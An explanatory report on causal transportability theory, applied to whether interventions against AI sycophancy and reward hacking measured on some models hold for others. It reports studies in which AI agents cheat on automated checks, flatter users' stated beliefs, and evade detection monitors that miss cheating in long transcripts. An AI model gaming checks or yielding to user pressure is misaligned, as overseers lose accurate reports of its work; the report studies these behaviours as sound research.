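# When a finding about some AI models holds for others: transportability theory and its effect modifiers

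## What it means for a result to carry over

Transportability theory is the part of causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, that deals with applying a causal result measured in one population to another. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed it in the 2010s, using causal graphs called selection diagrams that mark where two populations may differ. Most applications so far are in medicine and the social sciences. The same problem comes up in AI research when an experimenter tests an intervention on a handful of models and someone else wants to rely on the result for a different model.

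In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They trained a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, on true/false questions in which the user had already stated a view. For each question they sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a guess at how the whole group would answer, and they rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. Nobody had to supply the correct answers. On test questions, the share of answers that flipped under the user's pressure fell from 23% to 4%.

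They then repeated the training on four other open models of similar size. In a second test, where the user pushes back over five turns, all five models held out longer on average, though the gain was statistically significant in only three. On the original true/false test, the flip rate fell by 9 percentage points in Phi-3-mini but rose by 3 points or less in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Mytsyk and colleagues tested no model above four billion parameters, and they list larger models as future work. If a company wants to use the method on a large commercial model, should it expect a drop of 19 points, as in SmolLM3, or no drop at all?

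### From pretraining to deployment

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they start with random weights and adjust them until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

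Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers may train the model to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning), to favour answers that people or other models prefer (preference training), or to earn a high score on answers it generates itself (reinforcement learning). Mytsyk and colleagues' method applies one more round of reinforcement learning to models that have already been post-trained. The training recipe is everything a developer controls in this process: the architecture, data, optimizer, schedule and random seed. Models that share central parts of their recipe form a model family.

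Models can acquire the same behaviour at different stages of training. Mytsyk and colleagues write that reinforcement learning often causes sycophancy, because human raters tend to like agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) measured sycophancy at every major training checkpoint of three open models and found that it was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Two models could therefore be equally sycophantic on release for different reasons, and a treatment that works on one might work less well on the other.

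A finished model runs inside a deployment setup, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), any tools, the agent software that lets the model act over many steps, the sampling settings, the reasoning budget and the numerical precision. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can train the model further. Others keep the weights private and sell access through a programming interface. An outsider can change the prompt of such a closed model, but can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service.

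### Treatments, outcomes and effects

In an experiment, the treatment is what the experimenter changes, and the outcome is what the experimenter measures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied AI agents that share a record of their submissions. In one comparison, the treatment was seeing that a teammate had cheated to pass an automated check and that the cheat had been accepted. The outcome was whether the agent cheated on a later, unrelated problem. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

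Write X = 1 for the treatment and X = 0 for its absence, and let Y be the outcome. Every unit *i* (here, an agent) has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what it would do with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), what it would do without. The effect on that unit is the difference between them. The average causal effect is the mean of these differences over a population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

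Vaid's figures give an estimate of 0.70 − 0.32, or 38 percentage points. Pearl's notation do(x) means that somebody sets X to the value x rather than merely observing it. Agents that happen to come across cheats outside an experiment may also face harder problems, which may themselves lead to cheating. The share of these agents that cheat, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), therefore need not equal P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

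No one can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it, so medical trials assign treatment at random and compare groups. With an AI model, an experimenter can copy the weights and run the same model with and without the treatment. Because a model usually samples its answers, its potential outcome is best understood as a probability over many runs. An effect within one model is therefore comparatively easy to establish, but it is harder to tell whether the effect holds in another model.

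An effect modifier is a characteristic of the unit or setting with which the size or direction of a treatment's effect varies. If a drug works better in older patients, age is an effect modifier, and the drug's average effect depends on the proportion of older patients in the population. An average effect is therefore incomplete unless the population is specified.

### Rates and effects

An effect is different from a rate, which is how often something happens under one condition. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists rates. Its reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results available in early December 2026, the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic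 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer can use these rates to choose between models, but they don't show how much a new prompt or another round of training would change any model's rate.

Measuring an effect requires varying the treatment. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking puzzles under three system prompts. The neutral prompt did not mention cheating, the plain one told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the "severe" one listed forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks under the neutral prompt, 18.6% under the plain one and 8.5% under the severe one. On average, the severe prompt therefore lowered the rate by 24.5 percentage points relative to the neutral one. The table shows how that effect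 differed for six of the models, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Severe prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 0.0% | −65.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.5% | 0.0% | −56.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | 43.5% | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

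Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20 started out almost level, attempting to cheat on 13 and 12 of the 23 tasks. Under the severe prompt, Sonnet 5 attempted to cheat on none and Grok 4.20 on 10. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of one model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so Grok's drop of two may be noise. But the difference between the two models' drops is much larger than four tasks.

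A model's starting rate still matters because it limits how large an effect can be. DeepSeek-R1-0528 never tried to cheat, so no prompt could have reduced its cheating. Similarly, Qwen3-4B flipped on only 10% of questions before any training, so it had little room to improve (Mytsyk et al.). The starting rate is therefore a natural candidate for an effect modifier, though the table shows that it cannot be the only one. Its role also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. A treatment that halves every model's rate takes one model from 40% to 20% and another from 10% to 5%. The proportional effect is the same for both, but the effect in percentage points is four times as large for the first model.

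Transportability theory is mainly about the effects of treatments. Anyone who can query a model can directly measure how often it shows a behavior, but measuring a treatment's effect requires applying the treatment to the model. That may be impossible if the treatment is a fine-tuning method and the model is closed.

### Internal, construct and external validity

We need to know what a study established before asking whether its effect carries over. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) write a causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β is the effect and γ is the conditions under which the claim holds. Internal validity means that the treatment, rather than chance or a prior difference between the groups, produced the measured difference. Construct validity means that α and β are labelled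 correctly, and external validity concerns the conditions, γ.

An invented experiment illustrates this. Researchers in Riverside County, California, randomly send people with a jury summons either an ordinary reminder or a postcard that threatens fines and imprisonment. The threat raises turnout by 10%. The researchers conclude that enforcement messages cause juror turnout, but when they repeat the experiment in richer Orange County next door, they find no effect. The randomization was sound. The claim could have failed on construct validity, for instance if the threatening postcard had worked only because its text was longer, but in this case it failed because γ was too broad.

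Construct validity needs particular care with AI models, because a number can improve for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the sycophancy study, the automatic rule for choosing among saved versions of Phi-3-mini picked one that gave identical answers with and without the user's opinion. Such a model never flips, even if it has learned nothing about honesty, so when Mytsyk and colleagues noticed this, they chose an earlier version by hand. In Qwen3-4B, under the prompt that also asks for a prediction, the number of test questions with readable answers in both conditions rose from 67 to 100, so part of any gain there came from better formatting.

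Definitions of cheating also differ. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Kouremetis and colleagues also count a web search for a published solution, even when the prompt contained no rule against it. Some of their 24.5-point drop may therefore have occurred because models were told about a rule, not because they became less likely to break rules.

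A measured difference between models may also reflect a difference in detection rather than in effect. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases, and NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures show only what its tool detected. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added pattern matching and human review to catch it. Without such checks, a model that works at greater length could appear to cheat less than other models because more of its cheating goes undetected.

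### Generalizing and transporting

External validity covers two tasks. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) use "generalizability" for inferences from a sample to the population it came from, and "transportability" for inferences from a sample to another population. A pollster who interviews 1,000 random voters and reports on the electorate is generalizing. The jury researchers who expected their Riverside result to hold in Orange County were transporting it, since no Orange County resident could have been in their sample.

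The five models Mytsyk and colleagues studied could support a weak generalization to open, instruction-tuned models of three to four billion parameters. It is weak because the five were chosen by hand, not sampled at random. An inference to a large commercial model is transport, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Vaid's experiments ran 20,111 agents on six models, but for a question about a seventh model, the relevant sample size is much closer to six than to 20,111.

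Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that neither a model's family nor its starting rate predicts how it will respond to a prompt, so evaluators must test every model. This is the best advice where it is possible to follow, but it does not help a company that cannot access the weights or a researcher who wants to know about a model that does not exist yet. They have to reason from models that have already been tested, so they need to know which differences between those models and the target could change the effect.

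SmolLM3-3B and a large commercial model differ in their training data, post-training, size, architecture, and surrounding software. Most of these differences may not change the effect. If the two populations do not differ in anything that modifies the effect (an effect modifier), the result carries over unchanged, which is called direct transport. If they do differ in an effect modifier, and researchers can measure it in both populations, they may still be able to compute the effect in the target population. If they cannot measure it, the 19-point drop in SmolLM3 may be a poor guide to the effect in the target. The central question is therefore which differences between models researchers must measure before they can apply a finding about some models to others.

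A single failed replication cannot show which difference between two populations changed the effect. When the postcards had no effect in Orange County, the researchers in the example reasoned that affluence suppresses the effect. But neighbouring counties differ in many ways besides income, so the comparison cannot establish that income was responsible. Likewise, a small model and a large one differ in many ways besides size, so one comparison between them cannot show that size caused a difference in results.

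## Selection diagrams and the transport formula

The jury researchers looked for a difference between the counties only after their result had failed to carry over. In transportability theory, researchers list the causal mechanisms that might differ between the two populations before anyone has measured the treatment's effect in the target population. They use this list to work out whether the result can carry over and, if so, what they must measure in the target.

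In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim consider researchers who can run experiments in the study population but can only observe the target population. P denotes probabilities in the study population and P* denotes probabilities in the target. They use "causal effect" for the whole distribution of the outcome under a treatment, P(y | do(x)). Subtracting P*(y | do(X = 0)) from P*(y | do(X = 1)) gives the difference between treatment and no treatment in the target. The effect is transportable if every causal model that fits all the data and assumptions gives the same value for P*(y | do(x)).

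### Causal graphs and blocked paths

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Suppose that age (Z) affects whether people take a treatment (X), and that the treatment affects their health (Y). The graph is then Z → X → Y. Behind each node stands a mechanism, a function that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from unmeasured background factors, written u:

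Z = f(u₁),  X = g(Z, u₂),  Y = h(X, u₃)

Researchers do not need to know the functions, because the graph records only which variables enter each one. Its strongest assumptions are therefore the arrows it leaves out. This graph has no arrow from Z to Y, so it assumes that age affects health only through the treatment. If an unmeasured factor such as wealth affects two variables, researchers join them with a dashed, two-headed arc.

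An experimenter who sets X to x overrides the mechanism that normally determines X. People no longer choose the treatment, so their age no longer influences whether they get it. In the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points at X and leaving the rest unchanged.

The graph also shows which variables carry information about which others. A path is any chain of connected nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Along the path Z → X → Y, age carries information about health only because it carries information about treatment. Among people who all took the treatment, age gives no further information about health along this path, so holding X fixed blocks it. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks the path between its effects. Children with bigger feet read better because age affects both foot size and reading, but among children of the same age, foot size is unrelated to reading ability.

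The rule is reversed where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C. Two coin tosses are independent. But if someone reports that at least one came up tails, and the first turns out to be heads, then the second must have been tails. The report is a common effect of the two tosses, and knowing it makes them dependent. Such a meeting point blocks a path unless it, or one of its effects, is held fixed. A set of variables that blocks every path between two nodes "d-separates" them, and the nodes are independent once that set is held fixed.

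### Selection nodes

To turn a causal graph into a selection diagram, researchers add a square node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between study and target. The difference may lie in the function or in the distribution of its background factors. Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, describe S as a switch between the two populations. If s* is the setting for the target, then by definition

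P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

Researchers can add a selection node without knowing how a mechanism differs between the populations, or even whether it does. Leaving one out is a strong assumption, because it means the mechanism is the same in both. Suppose a diagram for two cities has an arrow from S to age but none from S to health. The cities may then have different age distributions, but people of the same age who get the same treatment must have the same distribution of health outcomes in both. If one city's hospitals gave better follow-up care, this assumption would be false, and the diagram would need a second selection node pointing at health.

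Researchers can use a study to learn about a target population only if they leave selection nodes off some variables, which assumes that the populations share the mechanisms behind those variables. If very cautious researchers pointed selection nodes at every variable, they would not be assuming any shared mechanism. They could then learn nothing about the target from the experiment, only from the target's own observational data.

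The theory also assumes that both populations share the same graph. Each variable's function may differ in any way between the populations, but it must take the same inputs in both. Pearl and Bareinboim indicate how to relax this assumption, though they leave aside extreme cases in which a causal arrow is reversed between the two populations.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the theory with three examples. In each, researchers have run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York City, where they can only observe people. A variable Z is distributed differently in the two cities, and what the researchers should do about it depends on what Z is and why it differs.

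Suppose first that Z is age, that New Yorkers are older on average, and that the cities differ in nothing else that matters. S points at age, and age affects health. The trial has measured the effect in every age group, so the researchers can average these effects using New York's age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

This is a transport formula. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population statistics, so nobody has to run an experiment in New York.

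In an invented case, the treatment raises a health score by 2 points in young people and by 10 points in old people. If 75% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points. If only 25% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect there is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8 points. The treatment does the same for a person of a given age in both cities, yet its average effect is twice as large in New York. (The calculation needs overlap: if the trial had included no old people, nobody would know the 10.)

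Demographers have made this kind of correction for more than a century and call it standardization. Saying when it is correct is harder, and the second example shows how it can fail. Here, researchers in both cities have recorded language skill, which tends to be higher in older people, but not age. Skill has no effect on the treatment or on health, and correlates with them only because age affects all three. More New Yorkers than Angelenos are highly skilled, but adjusting for that difference by putting skill into the formula in place of age can give the wrong answer.

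The table shows two ways the same difference in skill could have arisen. The figures are invented and are per 100 people, with the skilled in brackets. The effect is still 2 points in the young and 10 in the old.

| City | Young (skilled) | Old (skilled) | All skilled | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 75 (15) | 25 (20) | 35 | 4 |
| New York, if its young people learn earlier | 75 (45) | 25 (20) | 65 | 4 |
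| New York, if its people are older | 25 (5) | 75 (60) | 65 | 8 |

In the Los Angeles trial, the average effect is about 6.6 points among skilled people and 2.6 among the rest, only because more of the skilled are old. Reweighting these figures to New York's 65% share of skilled people gives 0.65 × 6.6 + 0.35 × 2.6, or about 5.2 points, which is wrong in both cases. If young New Yorkers learn earlier, the two cities have the same age distribution, and the right answer is the 4 points from Los Angeles, without reweighting. If New Yorkers are older, the right answer is 8. Reweighting by skill doesn't give 8 because a skilled New Yorker is then much more likely to be old than a skilled Angeleno.

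The figures for skill are the same in both versions of New York, so collecting more of them would not help tell the two apart. The researchers have to know why skill differs. For this reason, Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

In the third example, Z is cholesterol, which lies between the treatment and the outcome. A trial shows that a drug lowers cholesterol and prevents heart disease, and that cholesterol is a good predictor of heart disease. Other companies then sell products that lower cholesterol. Some years later, people's cholesterol responds differently to the original drug, and researchers want to know how well the drug now prevents heart disease. The target is the same city at a later date, and S points at cholesterol.

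Age has the same distribution among treated and untreated people in a randomized trial. Cholesterol does not, because the drug changes it, so a single set of weights P*(z) would be wrong. The researchers need the target's cholesterol levels separately for people who take the drug and people who do not:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

Suppose that in the trial, 5% of treated people with low cholesterol and 15% of treated people with high cholesterol had a heart attack. The drug brought 80% of treated people to a low level, so their overall rate was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. If only half of treated people in the later population reach a low level, the predicted rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. The researchers predict the rate for untreated people in the same way and compare the two.

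The formula assumes that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol. If health-conscious people were more likely to take the drug and also ate better, the levels observed among drug takers, P*(z | x), would look better than the levels the drug itself produces, P*(z | do(x)). Researchers who worry about this can run a second experiment in the target population and measure only cholesterol. It would cost more than observation, but they would not have to wait for heart attacks to occur.

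### Separating sets

One condition explains all of these answers. A set of variables is a separating set if holding it fixed makes the outcome under treatment independent of the selection nodes. To test a candidate set, researchers delete the arrows into X, since an experiment overrides them, and check whether the set together with X blocks every path from S to Y. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set that passes "S-admissible". By their Theorem 2, the effect at each level of such a set is the same in the study and the target.

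The proof is short. Take the effect in the target among people with a given value z. By the definition of S, this is the effect among people with that value when the switch is set to the target:

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z, s*)

If Z blocks every path from S to Y, then knowing which population a person belongs to doesn't help predict the outcome once we know their treatment and value of Z. We can therefore drop s*, leaving P(y | do(x), z), which the researchers measured in their trial. This is an application of the first rule of the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. If Z precedes the treatment, averaging over the target population's distribution of Z then gives the formula from the age example.

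In that example the path from S to the outcome is S → age → health, and fixing age blocks it. When young New Yorkers learn language earlier, the path is S → skill ← age → health. Two arrows meet at skill, so the path is already blocked and the empty set is a separating set. The result therefore carries over unchanged, which is called direct transport. Reweighting by skill holds skill fixed, which opens the path and moves the estimate from the correct 4 points to 5.2. When New Yorkers are older, S points at age. The path S → age → health then stays open whether or not the researchers adjust for skill, and nothing they have measured can separate the outcome from S.

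In the cholesterol example, fixing cholesterol blocks the path S → cholesterol → heart disease. But if diet affects both cholesterol and heart disease, fixing cholesterol also opens another path, S → cholesterol ← diet → heart disease. The formula is then wrong unless the researchers also measure diet and add it to the set. This condition is hard to meet for any variable between treatment and outcome, because such a variable usually has many other causes, and some of them are likely to affect the outcome too.

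Researchers therefore need to adjust for a set of variables that blocks the paths from S to Y. They should not adjust for every difference they can see, because an extra variable may open a path that was closed. The formulas also show which variables they can leave unmeasured. For example, one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams has seven variables and two selection nodes. Researchers don't need to measure two of the seven variables in either population, and from the target population they need only the distribution of one variable and the relation between two others.

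Some differences between populations do not affect transport. Suppose New Yorkers are more likely than Angelenos to choose the treatment, so S points only at X. Deleting the arrows into X removes the arrow from S, leaving no path from S to Y. The number of people who would choose a treatment does not change its effect on someone who gets it. Cinelli and Bareinboim conclude more generally that differences in potential effect modifiers matter for transport, but differences in the propensity to receive treatment do not.

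These variables are only potential effect modifiers, because a graph cannot show whether a variable actually modifies the effect. An arrow from age to health means only that age may affect health. The theory treats every such variable as if it might also change the treatment's effect, which Pearl and Bareinboim describe as a worst-case analysis. If being old changed a person's health score by the same amount with or without the treatment, the difference between treated and untreated people would be the same at every age and would carry over to New York without adjustment. Researchers who can defend such an assumption can transport more than the diagram alone allows.

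### When no formula exists

In more complicated diagrams, researchers may have to apply the rules of the do-calculus many times. They start from P(y | do(x), s*) and try to rewrite it until no term contains both do and s*. Terms with do but no s* can be estimated from experiments in the study population, and terms with s* but no do can be estimated from observations of the target. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, which nobody has run.

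Sometimes the target effect cannot be rewritten in terms of the available data. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give the smallest such diagram, in which the treatment X affects Y, a hidden factor U affects both, and S points at Y. They prove that transport is impossible by constructing two causal models that match on everything the researchers can observe but differ in the target effect.

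In both models U is a fair coin toss, and people left to themselves take the treatment exactly when U = 1. In the study population, Y = 1 exactly when X and U differ under both models, so the trial would give the same result under either. The models differ in the target population. In the first, Y = 1 there exactly when X and U are equal, and in the second, Y = 1 for everyone. Nobody assigns treatments in the target, so X and U are always equal there, and an observer sees Y = 1 every time under both models. But treating the whole target population would give Y = 1 for half of the people under the first model and for all of them under the second.

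The same construction works for the difference between treatment and no treatment. In the target, let Y equal X under one model and U under the other. Since X and U are equal in everyone observed, the data are again identical, yet the treatment determines the outcome in the first model and has no effect in the second. A larger sample would not help distinguish the models.

Transport becomes possible if either problem is removed. Without the hidden factor, the researchers could estimate the effect from the target's own data as P*(y | x) and would not need the trial. If there were no arrow from S to Y, the trial result would apply directly to the target. Transport also fails when X affects Y through an intermediate variable, S points at that variable, and a hidden factor affects both it and X.

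Bareinboim and Pearl's 2012 paper *Transportability of Causal Effects* gave a necessary and sufficient condition for transport from one study. Their 2013 algorithm takes any selection diagram and returns either a transport formula or the part of the diagram that makes transport impossible. They proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that when it fails, no other method could succeed with the same assumptions and data. They also proved that the do-calculus is complete in the same sense. These guarantees are relative to the diagram, so if a selection node is missing, the algorithm may return a formula that gives the wrong answer.

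Two studies together can succeed where each one fails alone. Cinelli and Bareinboim give an example in which X affects Z and Z affects Y. Say that a drug lowers blood pressure, and that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. Study A randomized the drug, in a population whose blood pressure responds to it as in the target but whose risk of stroke may not be comparable. Study B randomized blood pressure itself, by some other means, in a population whose strokes depend on blood pressure as in the target but whose response to the drug may differ. If the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure, and no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and strokes, then

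P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_B(y | do(z)) P_A(z | do(x))

Suppose the drug raises the share of people with low blood pressure from 20% to 70% in study A, and the stroke rate in study B is 4% among people with low blood pressure and 10% among those with high. The drug should then reduce the stroke rate in the target from 8.8% to 5.8%, although neither study measured that effect in a comparable population. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2014) extended the completeness results to several studies, each with its own limited set of experiments.

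### Threats and licensing assumptions

All of this requires a selection diagram, which researchers often do not know enough to draw. They would have to decide whether each mechanism that matters is the same in a population where they have never run an experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph.

They reply that researchers who carry results from one place to another make such assumptions anyway. The older literature on external validity mostly listed "threats", or explanations of what could go wrong, and rarely stated "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result does carry over. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism of it. They write that researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A selection diagram puts the assumptions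 where critics can dispute them one at a time. Even researchers who cannot complete the diagram can use it to see which missing knowledge their conclusion depends on.

This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it does not help researchers find out whether they are true. In the language example, the effect is 4 points under one diagram and cannot be determined under the other. The theory shows that the researchers must find out why skill differs, but it does not supply the answer. Choosing another statistical method would not avoid the problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the exchange with Bareinboim published as *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), preferred multilevel models that partly pool results across populations, but those models also rest on assumptions.

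Data can sometimes stand in for the diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, combine a trial in the study population with observations of the target, where some people already take the treatment. They look for a set of pre-treatment variables Z for which the outcomes in the trial match the outcomes observed in the target:

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

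The two sides can differ because Z fails to separate the outcome from the selection nodes or because a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome in the target. If the two sides match, and the match isn't due to two errors cancelling out, neither problem is present and the researchers can pool both datasets. The method starts with even odds that a given set passes, updates those odds using the data, and searches only among the variables most closely tied to the outcome. In simulated and partly simulated data, Lelova and colleagues found that it correctly identified bias from transport and improved effect estimates.

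Because the match tests for both problems at once, the method can reject a set of variables that would have been good enough. In one of the paper's examples, two variables separate the outcome from the selection nodes, so the trial's results would carry over at each level of those variables, and someone who knew the graph could use the trial. But a hidden factor distorts the target's observational data, so the data do not match the trial's results and the method returns no answer. The method also works only if some people in the target already take the treatment.

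## A causal diagram for an experiment on AI models

Pearl and Bareinboim's units are people, and their two populations are cities. To use the theory on AI models, researchers must decide what the populations are, which variables belong in the graph and where the selection nodes go. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a treatment on an AI model and states what must be true for that effect to hold in another model, though it does not use selection diagrams.

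### The effect of changing a recipe

Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a developer cannot train it twenty times with extra maths data and twenty times without to see whether the data improves its reasoning. König and colleagues treat this as a problem of causal inference, in which researchers must approximate an experiment that nobody can afford to run.

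They write ψ for the training recipe, down to the random seeds. A treatment *a* is a change to the recipe, such as adding maths data, and *y* is an outcome, such as a score on a reasoning test. The outcome is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it. The "recipe-specific treatment effect" is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

These averages cover only the variation that nobody controls, because the recipe already fixes the seeds. Each effect is defined for a particular recipe, so the same maths data may add five points to one model's score and nothing to another's.

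Researchers who cannot run the ideal experiment replace some part of it. Many train small "proxy" models on a scaled-down version of the recipe and assume that the large model would respond the same way. Others compare existing models, which may differ in much besides the treatment. A few study a single training run, for instance by comparing documents the model trained on with documents it did not. But all the documents in a run change the same weights, so training on one may alter the result for another.

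Two of König and colleagues' formal assumptions concern the step from some models to another. Assumption 4 applies when a proxy recipe ψ′ stands in for the target recipe ψ:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Assumption 5 applies when researchers average over many recipes, such as those of all publicly documented model families. If Π is the distribution of those recipes, the assumption is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[τ(a, y; ψ′)], with ψ′ drawn from Π

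In the sycophancy study, under Assumption 4 with SmolLM3-3B as the proxy, a large commercial model's flip rate would also fall by 19 points. Under Assumption 5, with the average over all five models, it would fall by about 4 to 6 points, although none of the five models showed a fall of that size.

Both assumptions are equalities, so both amount to direct transport. A transport formula needs a weaker assumption, because it allows the study and target effects to differ as long as researchers can account for the difference. Suppose the sycophancy training lowers the flip rate by 20 points in models that became sycophantic during preference training, and by 2 points in models that were sycophantic before it. Researchers test one model of the first kind and four of the second, and find an average drop of 5.6 points. If the target is of the first kind, Assumption 5 fails, and Assumption 4 fails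 for four of the five possible proxies. Researchers who know when the target became sycophantic can still predict a drop of 20 points.

When the target is a single model, P*(z) puts all its weight on one value of z, so the transport formula gives the effect measured at that value. For a group of models, such as all the models a company has deployed, the formula averages the effect over the group.

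König and colleagues recognize that effects vary between recipes. They discuss scaling laws, trends that researchers fit to small models and extend to large ones. DeepSeek's developers used one to predict the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies that took a thousandth of the computing power. But other studies that König and colleagues cite found that scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mix of pretraining data stayed the same, and that conclusions about which data to use could reverse when another training setting changed. Researchers cannot tell from small models alone whether a trend will continue, so they have to train a larger model to check.

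### Nodes and arrows

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) contains a causal graph for a simpler experiment. A probabilistic finite automaton, a small random machine, generates the training text. The text affects the learned weights, and the weights affect the score. The machine also affects the score directly, because the score measures how well the model imitates it. The graph shows why researchers should intervene on a property of the text instead of selecting texts that happen to have it. Selection would also favour certain machines, which might be easier or harder to imitate.

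A diagram for a full language model needs more nodes. The one below combines König and colleagues' definitions with Pearl and Bareinboim's rules. It appears in neither paper, and the conclusions this report draws from it are not published findings.

pretraining data, architecture, size, random seed → base weights

base weights, architecture, post-training → final weights

final weights, architecture, deployment setup, prompt → behaviour

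The optimizer and the training schedule enter the diagram alongside the data. A finished model consists of an architecture and a set of final weights. Architecture has its own arrow to behaviour because it specifies which calculations to do with the weights.

The next step is to add a selection node for each way in which the study models and the target may differ.

| Selection node points at | Possible differences between study and target |
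|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Sources, languages, filtering, cut-off date |
| Architecture | Type and arrangement of the layers |
| Size | Number of parameters |
| Random seed | Initial weights, order of the training data |
| Post-training | Methods, examples, amount |
| Deployment setup | System prompt, tools, sampling settings, reasoning budget, numerical precision |
| Prompt | Topic, wording, language, length |

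No selection node points to the base weights, the final weights or behaviour. In medicine, leaving a selection node off the outcome is a strong claim about biology, but here it is closer to a matter of definition, because training and running a model are both calculations. Training turns a recipe into weights, and running the model turns weights, setup and prompt into an answer. Apart from random variation, the same inputs give the same result whoever does the calculation, so the mechanisms are shared as long as the diagram includes every input.

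That proviso can fail, for example when a developer passes a model's answers through a filter that outsiders don't know about. Behaviour then needs its own selection node. The recorded outcome needs one too if the study and the target use different judges to detect cheating. The conditions for transport in *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) include consistent measurement and the same treatment in both settings.

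Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* that the study and target must share variables and interventions as well as the graph. This coarse diagram fits almost any pair of language models, but one with a node for every layer or neuron would not, because a neuron in one model usually has no known counterpart in another. According to *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, even layer numbers are not comparable between the two.

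### Treatments before and after training ends

What researchers must know about the target depends on when the treatment takes place. Suppose they have tested a system prompt against cheating on one finished model and want to predict its effect on another. The two models may differ in data, architecture, size, seed and post-training, but these affect behaviour only through the finished model. Holding the architecture and the final weights fixed therefore blocks every path from those five selection nodes. If the researchers also hold the rest of the deployment setup and the user's prompt fixed, no open path remains. Writing *m* for the finished model, *e* for the rest of the setup and *q* for the prompt,

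P(y | do(x), m, e, q, s*) = P(y | do(x), m, e, q)

Once a model's architecture and weights are fixed, its training history has no further effect on its behavior. If two developers arrived at the same architecture and weights from different data, the system prompt would have the same effect on both models.

The separating set has to include the architecture as well as the weights, because the same weights can produce different behaviour in a different architecture. Data and architecture also both affect the weights, so holding only the weights fixed opens a path from the data through the weights and the architecture to behaviour.

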